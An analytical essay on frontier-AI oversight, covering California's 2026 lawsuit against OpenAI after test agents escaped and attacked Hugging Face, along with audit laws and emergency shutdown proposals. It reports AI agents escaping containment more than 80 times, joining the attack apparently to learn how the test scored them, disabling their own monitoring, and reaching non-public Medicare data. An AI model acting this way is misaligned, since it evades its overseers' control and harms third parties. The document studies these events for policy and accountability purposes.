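The EU's experience with Anthropic's Mythos, a model with strong hacking abilities, shows how long access can take. In July 2026 the Commission was still relying on negotiated access to American models (Bertuzzi, 2026, *Brussels pitches AI cybersecurity plan amid dependence on US models*). ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, began testing Mythos 5 only in September, after Anthropic had granted access (The New Indian Express, 2026, *EU's cybersecurity agency tests Mythos AI model after Anthropic grants access*). It received OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra about a week after launch (Gouin-Peyrot, 2026, *L'agence de cybersécurité européenne teste les "dangereux" Claude Mythos 5 et GPT‑6 Astra*), but even a week is too late to influence the decision to release a model.

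Since August the Commission has been able to compel access instead of negotiating for it. It is also building secure test environments to examine the most advanced models itself, according to etailment, a German trade publication. The environments need to be secure because a model escaping from a public laboratory would repeat the kind of accident that the testing is meant to prevent.

The independence of these tests would depend on what developers hand over. If the Commission received a model's weights, it could run the model on its own machines without the developer watching, and could change the tests whenever it liked. Developers would resist, with some reason, because every additional copy of the weights could be stolen. Article 92 expressly mentions source code but not weights. If the Commission had to access the model through the developer's computers, the developer would control the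 test conditions. The Commission says it is in close contact with OpenAI and Anthropic about the project, which is probably unavoidable but gives the two companies an early view of how it intends to test their models.

A test environment would help least with the questions the Commission asked in November. Testing a model in Brussels can show what it is able to do, but the Commission needs logs and witnesses to learn how often the model escaped from a laboratory in California or what the staff there knew. The Mondaq guide describes powers to inspect premises and interview people, but only in cases about AI systems that the AI Office supervises, such as a chatbot built by the same company as its model. It mentions no such powers for models themselves.

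The Commission's most independent source of such information may therefore be people inside the companies. In August the AI Office opened a confidential channel for people working with AI developers to report violations, and another for businesses that build products on their models. The Commission could learn from a single engineer's report which records to demand, and a developer that left them out of its answer would run a much higher risk of a fine. But the Commission can't rely on receiving such a report.

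Hungary has proposed a more dependable arrangement, which would require frontier laboratories to have independent evaluators on site. EU digital ministers discussed AI safety on 1 December 2026, according to Newsbomb's *Politico για Anthropic*, and several called for an international agreement. On-site evaluators could read the logs and question staff as incidents happened. But they would also work every day beside the people they were checking, as Boeing's authorized representatives did, so their independence would depend heavily on who chose and paid them.

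## The Hugging Face incident: who was held responsible

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing reached the public internet and attacked Hugging Face. California sued OpenAI over the attack four months later. No AI statute clearly prohibited what OpenAI did, so the state is relying on much older laws on nuisance and unfair business practices.

### July 2026: who knew what

The attack lasted from 11 to 13 July, according to OpenAI's own *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026). Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July. OpenAI found on 20 July that its agents had probably carried it out and announced an "unprecedented cyber incident" the next day, according to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). OpenAI had been testing two models, one of them unreleased, in an environment that was supposed to be isolated.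 The known harm was a break-in to another company's servers, with no reported injuries.

On 26 August, outside reviewers supplied much of the detail about the incident. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, found in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 had joined the attack, apparently to learn how the test was scoring them. OpenAI and Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit, published their own reports the same day.

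| Fact | Who supplied it | What an outsider would need to check it |
|---|---|---|
| Somebody attacked Hugging Face | Hugging Face | Hugging Face's server records |
| The attackers were OpenAI's agents | OpenAI | Both companies' records |
| About 700 agents took part | METR | OpenAI's logs |
| OpenAI learned of the attack from Hugging Face | OpenAI | OpenAI's internal messages and alerts |
| OpenAI lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing | OpenAI | OpenAI's logs, or victims who noticed |

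Only the top row of the table is independent of OpenAI. METR needed OpenAI's cooperation to study the agents' reasoning because OpenAI holds the record of it. METR's review is also better evidence about the agents than about the people running the test. The state alleges that in the weeks before the attack OpenAI "ignored or missed" signs that agents had escaped and were misusing other organizations' resources. Missing the signs would mean the monitoring system was poor, while ignoring them would mean staff saw a warning and carried on despite the risk to other people's computers. Internal messages could show which happened, but the state says it has not received detailed answers.

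### Which laws required a report

SB 53 did not require OpenAI to report the attack, because it caused no injuries or catastrophic harm. In early October, OpenAI disclosed a later episode in which agents it was using internally had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring. This episode might fall under SB 53's rule on models that deceive their developer, which applies even without harm, but that depends on details that OpenAI holds. The public can't tell whether OpenAI filed a report, because the reports are confidential.

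Data-breach laws did not fill the gap either. California requires a business that holds residents' unencrypted personal information to notify them if an intruder acquires it. If the agents had taken such data from Hugging Face, this duty would have applied to Hugging Face but probably not to OpenAI. Legislators wrote these laws with criminal hackers in mind, who cannot be expected to report their own attacks. A company whose software attacks someone by accident could reasonably be required to report the attack.

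The EU's AI Act does require reports of serious incidents, but it may not cover models that are still in testing.

### How far the gap is the legislature's responsibility

California's legislators tied most reports to injury. They had some reason to, since requiring a report of every odd thing a model does in a laboratory would overwhelm a small state office. But other safety laws require reports of near misses. American aircraft operators must notify the National Transportation Safety Board immediately if a flight-control system fails, even if nobody is hurt. The legislature could have written a similar rule for models that escape from a test, and California now wants to widen the definition of a reportable incident.

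A wider definition would have made little difference in July. OpenAI went public eight days after the attack ended, and SB 53 gives a developer 15 days after discovering an incident to report it. The state might have received a more detailed account, but not necessarily an earlier one. A wider definition would matter more for incidents without a victim as prominent as Hugging Face, because there may be nobody else to report them. But a developer can only report an incident it notices, so the monitoring duty that OpenAI proposed in August may matter more than a wider definition.

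Congress shares the responsibility. Barmann (2026) notes in *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight* that a comprehensive AI bill is still pending in Congress, even though OpenAI and Anthropic support it. In September, Bonta and attorneys general from both parties urged Congress in a letter to regulate large AI developers, according to the California Department of Justice. The lawsuit names only OpenAI because legislators don't have to defend themselves in court over gaps they leave in the law.

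### California's two claims

Bonta filed the suit on 16 November 2026 in San Francisco Superior Court. The California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* makes two claims. The first is under the Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. The second is under the part of the Civil Code that lets public officials act against a public nuisance, meaning a harm or hazard that affects a whole community or a considerable number of people.

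Bonta brings neither claim under SB 53, though that law could still enter the case indirectly, because a breach of another statute can count as an "unlawful" practice under the Unfair Competition Law. He also accuses OpenAI of failing to follow its own internal policies. Under SB 53 he would have to show that the policies were part of OpenAI's published framework and that the framework applied to an experimental model. Under the older law he can use the same failure as evidence that OpenAI misled people about its precautions. He may also have wanted more than fines, since he is asking the court to change how OpenAI tests its models.

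The deception claim is probably easier to prove than the nuisance claim, because it depends on comparing what OpenAI said with what it did. Bonta alleges that the company assured the public it tested experimental models under strict control and constant oversight. If agents were active on the internet for weeks without anyone at OpenAI reacting, that assurance was hard to justify. OpenAI could reply that its statements were too general to mislead anyone, or that they described a real system that failed. A company that had promised less would be in a stronger position, as with SB 53's frameworks.

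One difficulty with the nuisance claim is that Hugging Face is a single company, so Bonta also points to other incidents and to the risk that rogue agents will interfere with power grids, hospitals and banks. Courts have disagreed about how broadly nuisance law applies. In *People v. ConAgra* (2017), a California appeals court held former makers of lead paint liable because they had promoted it for use inside homes while knowing it was dangerous. Oklahoma's highest court took a narrower view in 2021, when it threw out a nuisance judgment against Johnson & Johnson over opioid marketing. California courts don't have to follow that decision, but they may share the Oklahoma court's worry that nuisance law could become a way to regulate any product.

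A court would also weigh the harm against the social value of the testing. Bonta's criticism of OpenAI for removing safeguards from the models it experiments on is weak, because a developer can't measure what a model can do if the model refuses to try, and regulators want the same tests done. His complaint about the test environment is stronger, because the more dangerous the model, the more reason OpenAI had to make sure it could not get out.

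### Could OpenAI have foreseen the attack?

Bonta calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" and notes that OpenAI has been warning about AI-powered cyberattacks for nearly a decade. Clément Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, said on 2 August that it had felt "very weird and unprecedented", according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*. Both could be right, because the legal test is usually whether the general kind of harm was foreseeable, even if the particular event was unprecedented.

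Bonta similarly cites OpenAI's more recent publications, including its October disclosure about disabled monitoring and a research report, published a month later, which found that models become harder to supervise as they become more capable. These are fair evidence of what the company knew. But if a company's warnings mainly help the people suing it, its lawyers will advise it to publish fewer of them, and regulators who depend on developers for information would then know less.

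### The 80 incidents and the subpoenas

OpenAI told Bonta's office that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. Bonta has described the Hugging Face attack as one of "80 known incidents", which makes the others sound like comparable attacks. Nobody has shown that they were. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) points out that they are cases the company reported about itself, not 80 separately confirmed cyberattacks. Some were serious. Bonta alleges that agents attacked databases of widely used code and gained administrator-level access to critical systems inside OpenAI. In other cases, an agent may only have opened a web page that it should not have been able to reach.

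The state could settle this with a list, but Bonta says OpenAI has refused to provide a detailed one. His office opened a formal investigation in September and served a subpoena at the end of that month. He alleges that the company answered his subpoenas with "a smattering of publicly available information", blog posts, and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders that described some of the incidents in general terms.

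If OpenAI deliberately withheld records it had to produce, that was sabotage in the sense of stalling an inquiry, but other explanations are less damaging. Less than seven weeks passed between the subpoena at the end of September and the lawsuit, and large companies often take longer than that to collect, review and argue over documents. Some of the logs could also help an attacker, which would justify redactions. OpenAI must have supplied something beyond public material, because the figure of 80 came from its own admission to Bonta's office. OpenAI spokesman Drew Pusateri says the company has engaged constructively with the office and will continue to do so.

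Bonta could have asked a judge to enforce the subpoenas before suing over the incidents. The lawsuit gives him another way to get the same records, since each side in a civil case can demand documents from the other and question witnesses under oath. A company that gives evasive answers at that stage risks sanctions from the judge. So the state may learn how the incidents happened even if it loses the case.

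In Kaplow and Shavell's model, firms confess only if they expect to fare worse by staying silent. OpenAI's admitted count now appears in the opening pages of a lawsuit against it, so another developer might conclude that it is safer not to count. The FAA's compromise is to generally waive penalties for pilots who report an inadvertent violation within ten days, unless it caused an accident. A similar rule for AI could waive penalties for a developer that promptly reported an escape, while still allowing people harmed by its agents to bring claims.

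### Was OpenAI singled out?

OpenAI has publicly replied that the lawsuit "appears to single out" one company over a challenge that every major AI laboratory has identified. Pusateri adds that since the attack OpenAI has published a technical report, commissioned and published an independent one, notified affected organizations and strengthened its safeguards, according to The Vanguard USA (2026).

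This is partly true. Anthropic also briefed the European Commission in July about models that had broken out of tests, and California has not sued it. But Bonta said in September that his office was examining Anthropic too, according to TheWrap, and he may have finished with OpenAI first. Private plaintiffs have targeted more companies. On 12 November a coalition of advocacy groups sued five leading AI companies to halt further development, according to LAist's *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (2026).

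Even if every laboratory tested models in the same way, that would not by itself excuse OpenAI. The best-known American case on this point is *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), in which two tugboats lost their barges in a storm after missing the weather forecast because they had no working radios. Their owners argued that most tugs didn't carry radios, but Judge Learned Hand held them liable because a whole industry can be slow to adopt a sensible precaution. Common practice is evidence of what is reasonable, but a court can decide that the practice itself was careless. METR has told Congress that many frontier developers rely mainly on other AI systems to monitor the models they test (Johnson, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree*). OpenAI could cite this as evidence that it was no worse than its rivals, though Bonta could use it to argue that they were all careless.

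California had financial reasons to leave OpenAI alone. The Los Angeles Times reports that venture capital for the AI industry, half of it linked to OpenAI and Anthropic, has helped turn the state's budget deficit into a surplus. Bonta sued anyway, which is some evidence that these companies have not captured his office.

### What OpenAI stands to lose

Bonta wants each defendant to pay a civil penalty of $2,500 per violation. The two named defendants are the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group, the company it oversees. If each of 80 incidents counted once against both, the penalties would total $400,000, which is trivial for OpenAI. But the total will depend far more on how the court counts violations than on the rate, because a court can also count them by how many people a company misled. In 2022 a California appeals court upheld about $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson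 for misleading marketing of pelvic mesh, under the Unfair Competition Law and a related law on false advertising. If a court found that OpenAI had misled a million users and counted each of them as a violation, the maximum would be $2.5 billion per defendant.

Bonta also wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the conduct. Those profits would be hard to calculate because the attack came from models in testing, at least one of which had no customers.

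The most consequential remedy might be an injunction, a court order requiring OpenAI to change how it tests models. A judge can hold a company in contempt for ignoring one. But somebody would have to define a safe test environment and check that OpenAI had built it, and a judge has much less technical help than the FAA had with the 737 MAX. The court might appoint an independent monitor, who would still need access to OpenAI's logs and staff.

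No court has yet ruled on whether OpenAI broke the law, and in California a defendant normally has 30 days after receiving a complaint to respond. The latest news of the case is from 22 November, when Bonta repeated his accusations in a newsletter (The Jerusalem Post's *California sues OpenAI over alleged AI safety failures*) but announced no new filing.

### Australia's Medicare portal

Another of the incidents has caused a separate dispute. Bonta alleges that OpenAI's models accessed non-public data from Australian government websites in June 2026, before the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI learned that its models had accessed a portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, weeks before it told the government.

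The delay could be innocent, since a company reviewing months of activity by thousands of agents may need time to work out which websites they reached and whether they saw anything private. But the government needed a warning more than a complete analysis. Until it knew, it could not close the security hole, preserve its own records or decide whether to warn patients. Australia's data-breach scheme, like California's, mainly requires the organization that holds people's data to notify them, and an agency can't do that for a breach it hasn't discovered.

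A developer could meet both needs by sending a short warning within a day or two and a full report later. Without a legal deadline, whether OpenAI waited too long is a matter of opinion, and the delay is hard to call sabotage.

### Meta and its testing contractor

Meta has blamed a contractor for a problem of its own. It said that Irregular, which tests the security of AI models for developers, had misconfigured a test. That may be accurate, but Meta benefits most if people believe it, and the configuration files would be better evidence.

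An independent contractor is liable for harm that its own carelessness causes. American courts generally don't hold its client liable too, but they may if the client chose an incompetent contractor, kept control over the part of the work that went wrong, or commissioned work that is unusually dangerous by nature. A client also remains responsible for some duties that courts consider too important to delegate. In *Maloney v. Rath* (1968), a driver's brakes failed because a mechanic had repaired them badly. California's Supreme Court held the driver liable for the crash even though she hadn't been careless herself, because a car owner can't pass on the responsibility for safe brakes.

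A court could treat the containment of a model with strong hacking abilities in the same way. The developer knows best what the model can do, and it decides whether to send it outside its own laboratory. If Meta gave Irregular a dangerous model without explaining the danger, Meta itself would have been careless, whatever Irregular did afterwards. The two companies can agree in their contract who will pay in the end, but that doesn't stop a victim from suing both.

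Who can afford to pay also matters. Suppose an escaped model causes $500 million of damage and the contractor has assets of $20 million. If only the contractor is liable, it can lose at most $20 million, so it has too little reason to spend money on prevention, and the developer has almost no reason to. Developers could then make their riskiest tests cheaper by outsourcing them to small firms. Joint liability would give both the developer and the contractor a reason to check the configuration before the test starts.

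### Is obeying the rules a defense?

OpenAI might argue that it had complied with every AI safety rule that applied to the test. In most American negligence cases, such compliance helps a defendant but does not decide the case, because regulations usually set a minimum and a reasonable company may have to do more. For example, a jury can find that a driver who kept to the speed limit was still going too fast for an icy road.

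California's nuisance law has a stronger defense for anything done under the express authority of a statute. Courts read this defense narrowly, so OpenAI would need a law that authorized this kind of testing, and SB 53 does not authorize it. The Unfair Competition Law has a similar exception. In *Cel-Tech v. Los Angeles Cellular* (1999), California's Supreme Court said that plaintiffs can't use the law to attack conduct that the legislature has clearly permitted, but it distinguished permitting conduct from failing to prohibit it. SB 53 does not address the Hugging Face attack, so it does not protect OpenAI.

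Congress could change this through federal law. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the Supreme Court blocked a patient's lawsuit over a burst catheter because federal law barred most such claims about medical devices that had passed the Food and Drug Administration's strictest review. A year later, in *Wyeth v. Levine*, it allowed a lawsuit over a drug's warning label that the same agency had approved. The main difference was that Congress had written a clause overriding state law for devices but not for drugs. A similar clause in a federal AI statute might make compliance with federal rules a full defense, which is one reason a company might support federal regulation.

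The case for a compliance defense depends on the regulator having set the standard and known the facts. A firm that has followed an expert regulator's instructions can fairly complain if a jury later decides those instructions were wrong, and firms would have more reason to comply if doing so protected them. Under SB 53, however, the developer writes its own framework, so a compliance defense would let it decide the limits of its own liability. The defense would also reward withholding information, because a company could get a lenient rule by hiding a danger and then cite that rule in its defense.

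Texas law presumes that a drug maker gave adequate warning if the Food and Drug Administration approved the warning. A patient can rebut this presumption by showing that the company withheld required information from the agency. But in *Lofton v. McNeil* (2012), a federal appeals court held that the patient can use this exception only if the agency has found that the company deceived it. A patient's case can therefore fail because the regulator never discovered the deception, and an AI regulator would be even less likely to discover such deception.

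### Why victims can rarely sue the regulator

Governments in the United States can be sued only to the extent that they consent. The Federal Tort Claims Act of 1946 allows many claims over carelessness by federal employees, but not over decisions that involve policy judgment. In *United States v. Varig Airlines* (1984), an airline and the families of passengers killed by a fire aboard a Boeing 707 argued that federal officials had been careless in certifying the aircraft. The Supreme Court rejected the claims. It held that the officials' decision to rely on the manufacturers they regulated, and to spot-check their work, was a policy choice about how to use limited staff, and so was protected from suit.

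The protection is weaker if the law leaves officials no choice. In *Berkovitz v. United States* (1988), the family of a baby who caught polio from a vaccine alleged that officials had licensed it without first receiving the required test data. The Supreme Court let the case go ahead because no official had discretion to skip that step.

California law similarly shields public bodies, in general, from claims that they failed to enforce a law, failed to inspect something or inspected it badly, but it allows some claims if they neglect a mandatory duty meant to prevent the injury. Hugging Face could hardly sue the state for not examining OpenAI's test environment, since no law required the state to do so.

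There are good reasons to give regulators immunity from lawsuits. Taxpayers would pay the damages, and an agency that could be sued over every approval might refuse to approve anything. Officials might also avoid inspecting a company if they could be sued for a bad inspection but not for skipping it. But immunity leaves the firm with nearly all the cost of a failure, even if officials ignored clear warnings, and if the firm can't pay, the victims may get nothing.

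A legislature could reduce that drawback by giving the regulator a few precise duties, such as acknowledging an incident report within two days or refusing an approval if test data are missing. A court can check whether an agency did these things without second-guessing its policy. SB 53 requires the Office of Emergency Services to review incident reports but doesn't define an adequate review, so someone harmed after a careless review would find it very hard to win a claim.

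## AI audit laws and the California proposals of November 2026

California has passed two laws about AI auditors but still does not require any developer to hire one. Newsom signed both on 9 September 2026. AB 1405 regulates the people who audit AI systems, and SB 813 lets the state designate some of them as experts in assessing risk. Two months later, a report commissioned by Newsom recommended compulsory audits and a power to shut down dangerous models.

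### Who may audit an AI developer

From 1 January 2029, nobody in California may sell or carry out a "covered AI audit" without registering with the state's Government Operations Agency. The law defines this as an audit of the internal controls a company needs to comply with state law (CalMatters, *AB 1405*, 2026). SB 53 requires large developers to follow their own safety frameworks, so checking whether OpenAI had followed its framework would probably count. Testing how well a model can hack might not, because it measures the model rather than the company's controls.

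An auditor must refuse a client if a financial or other interest would likely impair its judgment. It can't review its own work or assign anyone who worked for the client on the matter in question during the previous 12 months. A reasonable fee from the client does not count as a conflict, so developers can continue to choose and pay their auditors.

The rules are weaker for people who move from the auditor to the developer. The 2025 version of the bill barred auditors from taking a job with a client for 12 months after an audit. The Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis, *AB 1405 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2025), described this as a way to prevent collusion. The final law bars auditors from seeking or accepting such a job only while they are working on the audit, so an auditor could sign a lenient report and apply to the developer as soon as the audit ends. Legislators may have worried that a 12-month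 ban would keep specialists out of a profession that has too few of them.

The auditor has to give its report to the client, but not to the state or the public. The report must list any deficiencies and say whether the client followed its own safety standards. It must also describe any material gaps in the auditor's evidence or access, so there is at least a record if a developer restricts access. The auditor keeps its records for ten years, and an investigator could demand them.

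An auditor that discovers a serious danger may not be free to warn anyone. The 2025 version let auditors disclose confidential information in response to an official inquiry. The final law has no rule on confidentiality, so what an auditor may disclose depends largely on its contract with the developer. AB 1405 protects an auditor's employees if they report that the auditor is breaking the law, but not if they report that the client's model is dangerous.

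If an auditor breaks the rules, the agency can remove it from the register and refer the case to the attorney general. AB 1405 sets no fines of its own.

### Designation for specialists in risk

SB 813 creates a voluntary second tier. By 1 January 2028 the agency has to publish criteria for designating auditors as independent verification organizations (IVOs), which must show expertise in assessing the risks of AI systems. The statute allows an IVO to charge market rates to the company it assesses, as long as the payment does not depend on the result (GovBuddy, *SB 813*, 2026). But a developer that dislikes the result can still hire a different auditor next time.

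The agency must consult working groups that include AI safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies. Competitors may be good at exposing each other's excuses, since each knows what is technically possible. But their interests are likely to coincide on how demanding the criteria should be.

IVOs will report every year to the agency and the legislature on their methods and any relevant changes in their funding, but they don't have to report what they found at any developer.

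On 18 September Newsom signed Executive Order N-9-26, which brought some of these deadlines forward. According to a law firm's summary on Mondaq, the IVO criteria are now due by 1 May 2027. The summary gives two dates for opening the register, 1 May and 1 December 2027. Registration still does not become compulsory until 2029.

### What an audit is worth in court

SB 813 states that it does not require any company to hire an IVO or undergo an audit. Its main inducement to do so applies in lawsuits over harm caused by AI, where the fact that a system was audited to a standard identified under the law "is relevant to, but not conclusive of, the action."

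Developers would have gained much more from earlier versions. The March 2025 version would have given them immunity from civil suits over harm caused by models that a private body had certified, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025). A later version, summarized in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), replaced immunity with a presumption that the developer had taken reasonable care, which a victim could try to rebut. The final wording avoids the main danger of a compliance defense, which is that a developer could end a case just by producing a certificate.

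The law firm thinks courts may treat an audit as a mitigating factor but finds it unclear exactly what that would mean. An audit could also help the victim. If the report identified a weakness that the developer then ignored, the victim's lawyers would want to show the report to the jury.

Suppose a developer has a 30% chance of losing a lawsuit that would cost it $100 million. A clean audit report would cut that chance to 20%, but a report of a serious weakness that the developer then failed to fix would raise it to 50%. If the audit costs $2 million, the developer benefits only when the chance of a clean report is above about 73%. Voluntary audits would therefore appeal most to developers with few serious weaknesses, and to those that had found a lenient auditor.

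Illinois's SB 315 requires large developers to undergo an independent audit every year from 2028. A developer therefore can't avoid a bad report by skipping the audit, but it could still try to avoid one by picking a lenient auditor.

### Why OpenAI and Anthropic backed the bills

OpenAI and Anthropic backed the California bills, while several technology trade associations opposed them. The charitable explanation is that the two companies want outsiders to confirm their safety claims and want rivals to face the same scrutiny.

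Anthropic's other proposals support this explanation. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2026) quotes a June 2026 essay by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. The essay called for mandatory testing by qualified third parties for risks in cybersecurity, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research. Amodei wanted the government to be able to block the release of unsafe models, and he gave the FAA as an example. The FAA, however, had left much of the 737 MAX's certification to Boeing.

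Anthropic also published a framework that would give an independent evaluator access to the developer's most capable models and an unredacted copy of its risk report. The evaluator would publish a review of whether the redactions in the public version were appropriate, and could also publish concerns about the developer's conduct during the review. A company planning to deceive its evaluator would be unlikely to propose this framework.

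A less charitable explanation is that the California bills gave the companies benefits without requiring anything in return. Audits remain optional, a good audit may help a company in court, and company engineers get a place in the working groups. If audits later become compulsory, the largest developers will find them easiest to afford, as Stigler's theory would predict.

Both explanations fit the companies' support, because it required so little of them. In Toffel and Short's terms, an untrustworthy firm could have offered the same support. Anthropic's framework is stronger evidence, but it remains a proposal. The companies' response to measures that would reduce their control, such as letting officials choose their auditors, will be more informative.

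### How much an audit can establish

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) contains the most detailed plan for such audits. It proposes that auditors use non-public information to verify developers' safety and security claims. Several contributors work for organizations that assess AI models, including METR and Apollo Research, so they stand to gain from demand for audits.

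The plan has four AI Assurance Levels, and auditors need more access at each level. At the lower levels, they rely heavily on what the company tells them and can mainly assess individual systems. Brundage and colleagues recommend level 1, which matches the best current practice, for frontier AI in general, and level 2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. At level 2, auditors need more non-public information, rely less on the company's statements and examine the company as a whole.

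Levels 3 and 4 are not yet feasible, and only at the highest level could auditors rule out significant deception by the company. A developer that deceived its auditor as thoroughly as Volkswagen deceived regulators might pass any audit that is possible today. But it would have to falsify more records and involve more employees than it would without an audit, and one of those employees might reveal the deception.

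Brundage and colleagues envision auditors having access that includes a model's internal workings, its training process, the company's allocation of computing power, governance records and interviews with staff. Auditors now often get much less. METR said it had only "limited access" to information about OpenAI's o3 model, which made its results hard to interpret, according to TechRepublic's *California Needs AI Law to Protect from 'Irreversible Harms,' Experts Say*.

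Brundage and colleagues also want an audit's conclusions to lapse automatically when the assumptions behind them stop being true. If Boeing's safety analysis of MCAS had worked this way, it would have expired when the company made the system more powerful.

To limit conflicts of interest, the proposals would require auditors to disclose their financial relationships and use standard contract terms that prevent developers from shopping for a favorable auditor. They would also impose a waiting period on people moving between developers and auditors in either direction, whereas AB 1405 imposes one only on people who leave a developer. Brundage and colleagues also call for urgent work on ways to pay auditors that make them less dependent on the companies they audit.

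An auditor's shares in AI companies are a particular problem, and disclosing them does not remove the incentive they create. An auditor who owns $1 million of a developer's shares loses $50,000 if a critical report lowers the price by 5%. Shares in a rival could make the auditor too harsh. Anthropic's framework would exclude any evaluator with a financial interest in the developer. AB 1405 bans only interests likely to impair objectivity, so a court or the agency may have to decide how large a holding to allow.

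### The November report

*AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond* came out in mid-November 2026. California's Government Operations Agency wrote the report with advice from the Office of Emergency Services and four outside experts, according to *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026). One of the experts was Gillian Hadfield. She and Jack Clark had proposed a system of licensed private regulators in 2019, and the report recommends a similar one.

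The recommendations have no legal force unless the legislature adopts them. Legislators could introduce bills from 7 December, and Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to act quickly after taking office in January, as Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026) reported.

| | California's 2026 laws | Anthropic's framework | November report |
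|---|---|---|---|
| Must developers have an audit? | No | Yes, if the law covers them | Yes |
| Who chooses the auditor? | The developer | The developer | Possibly state officials |
| Who gets the findings? | The developer | The public, in a published review | State regulators, without redactions |

### Standards and the choice of auditor

SB 53 lets developers reduce their obligations by promising little in their safety frameworks. The report proposes that the state set baseline standards for safety, security and transparency. Licensed independent verification organizations (IVOs) would turn these into testing procedures, according to an Anadolu Agency story relayed in UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*.

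The state would still need engineers from the companies to explain which tests are meaningful, and it would need the standards to arrive on time. Under the report's proposal, California's standards would refer to national and international ones, but Europe's standards for high-risk AI were so late that companies got more time to comply. The legislature could reduce the risk of delay with a simple interim rule. For example, until a better standard existed, developers might have to allow 50 attempts at each dangerous task and report the result.

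Licensing addresses the risk that developers will seek out lenient auditors. CalMatters reports that the state could revoke the license of an auditor that was no longer independent or competent. But proving leniency would require comparing the audit with the developer's own records and probably repeating some tests. Brundage and colleagues propose an "auditor of auditors" for this, modeled on the board that oversees the auditors of American public companies. The state would also need milder penalties than revocation, because officials would hesitate to remove one of only a few licensed auditors.

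The report also asks the state to consider having officials assign evaluations, so that developers no longer hire their own auditors. Rif Saurous, who works at METR, told a California Senate hearing in October that auditors are "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships with the [AI] labs" because they want the labs to keep working with them.

This testimony is credible because it reflects badly on Saurous's own profession, although it does not show that METR ever softened a finding. Auditors would face this pressure even if they worked for free, because a developer can cut off their access to its models. Paying them from a central fund would not change that. Officials would have to assign the auditor, and the law would have to guarantee the access the auditor needs.

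Having an official assign auditors creates a new opportunity for influence, because a developer could lobby that official. California could prevent this by assigning auditors at random, as Gujarat does, even if only a few were qualified for a particular job.

According to CalMatters, companies would still pay the auditors' fees, plus a surcharge to fund CalCompute, a public cloud computing project. The surcharge could give developers a slightly stronger reason to prefer superficial audits, unless the state fixed the fee or the amount of work. If it were 10%, for example, it would add $200,000 to the price of a $2 million audit but only $50,000 to that of a superficial $500,000 audit.

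### Getting information out of the company

A developer can currently keep a bad audit report to itself. Brundage and colleagues note that developers can also influence the timing, scope and publication of outside assessments. The November report would require auditors to give state regulators their unredacted findings, so a developer could no longer hide an unwelcome conclusion from regulators, though it could still withhold evidence from the auditor. AB 1405's requirement to describe gaps in access would be much more useful if regulators also received that description, because they could then ask the developer why it had refused access.

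Regulators would also need staff who understand the findings. If they relied on the auditor to explain its own report, the state would depend on a private body for the expertise it lacked when dealing with developers.

To keep companies from delaying bad news, the report would cut the deadline for reporting critical safety incidents from 15 days to 48 hours, which is shorter than New York's 72 hours. It would also widen the range of incidents that companies have to report. A developer would still have to notice the incident and classify it correctly. In the first 48 hours it may not know which model was responsible or what the model reached, so the state should expect early reports to contain mistakes. If the state punished honest mistakes, companies might put off officially "discovering" incidents.

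The report proposes extending whistleblower protection to contractors and former employees. This addresses concealment within the company, which auditors and incident reports cannot reliably expose. Contractors often run safety tests. The extension might also cover an auditor's staff, whom AB 1405 does not protect when they warn about a client's model. Former employees cannot be fired, but a developer could sue them for breaking a confidentiality agreement.

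In 2025, a coalition of industry groups including TechNet opposed AB 1405's whistleblower rules, arguing that existing laws already protected employees and that overlapping rules would confuse them. This argument is weaker for contractors, who may not count as employees under those laws. Even with whistleblower rules, the state can't make anyone come forward, and a company can limit what a whistleblower could reveal by telling each person very little.

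Developers would also have to disclose how much computing power they use to automate AI development. The state could then cap recursive self-improvement, in which a model designs its successor without human input. This would be among the hardest rules to check, because the work happens entirely inside the company. An auditor with access to the computing logs could see how much computing each project used, but would need help from staff to tell whether people or models were directing the research.

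### Emergency shutdown orders

The report's most drastic proposal would let officials order a developer to halt a dangerous model that it refuses to contain. Officials would need compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophe or a serious risk that people would lose control of the model. The developer could challenge the order in court and ask a judge to suspend it, but would have to obey it immediately.

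In an ordinary dispute, a company can benefit from stalling because it can keep doing what it wants until it loses. Under a shutdown order, each day of argument would cost the company money, so it would have a reason to produce its evidence quickly.

The state would still depend on the developer's logs for most of the evidence of danger and on its engineers to carry out the order. The report therefore recommends that large developers prove in advance that they can shut their models down. A demonstration is useful only if it resembles a real emergency. Turning off a chatbot on one cluster of computers does not prove that a company could stop thousands of agents running on rented machines. An order to the developer also could not recall a model whose weights had been stolen or published.

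Governments might misuse this power. A governor could threaten a company that had criticized the administration, or act on a tip from a competitor. A mistake would also be expensive. A developer with annual revenue of $40 billion, all of it from the model in question, would lose about $110 million a day, and hospitals and businesses that relied on the model would suffer too.

Under the report's safeguards, officials would have to use the least restrictive measure that removed the threat, which might only mean disconnecting a model from the internet. They would also have to lift the order once the imminent danger had passed. After each order, the Office of Emergency Services would investigate what had happened and update its guidance. Judges could also limit abuse, but they would need technical advice from someone other than the developer and the officials.

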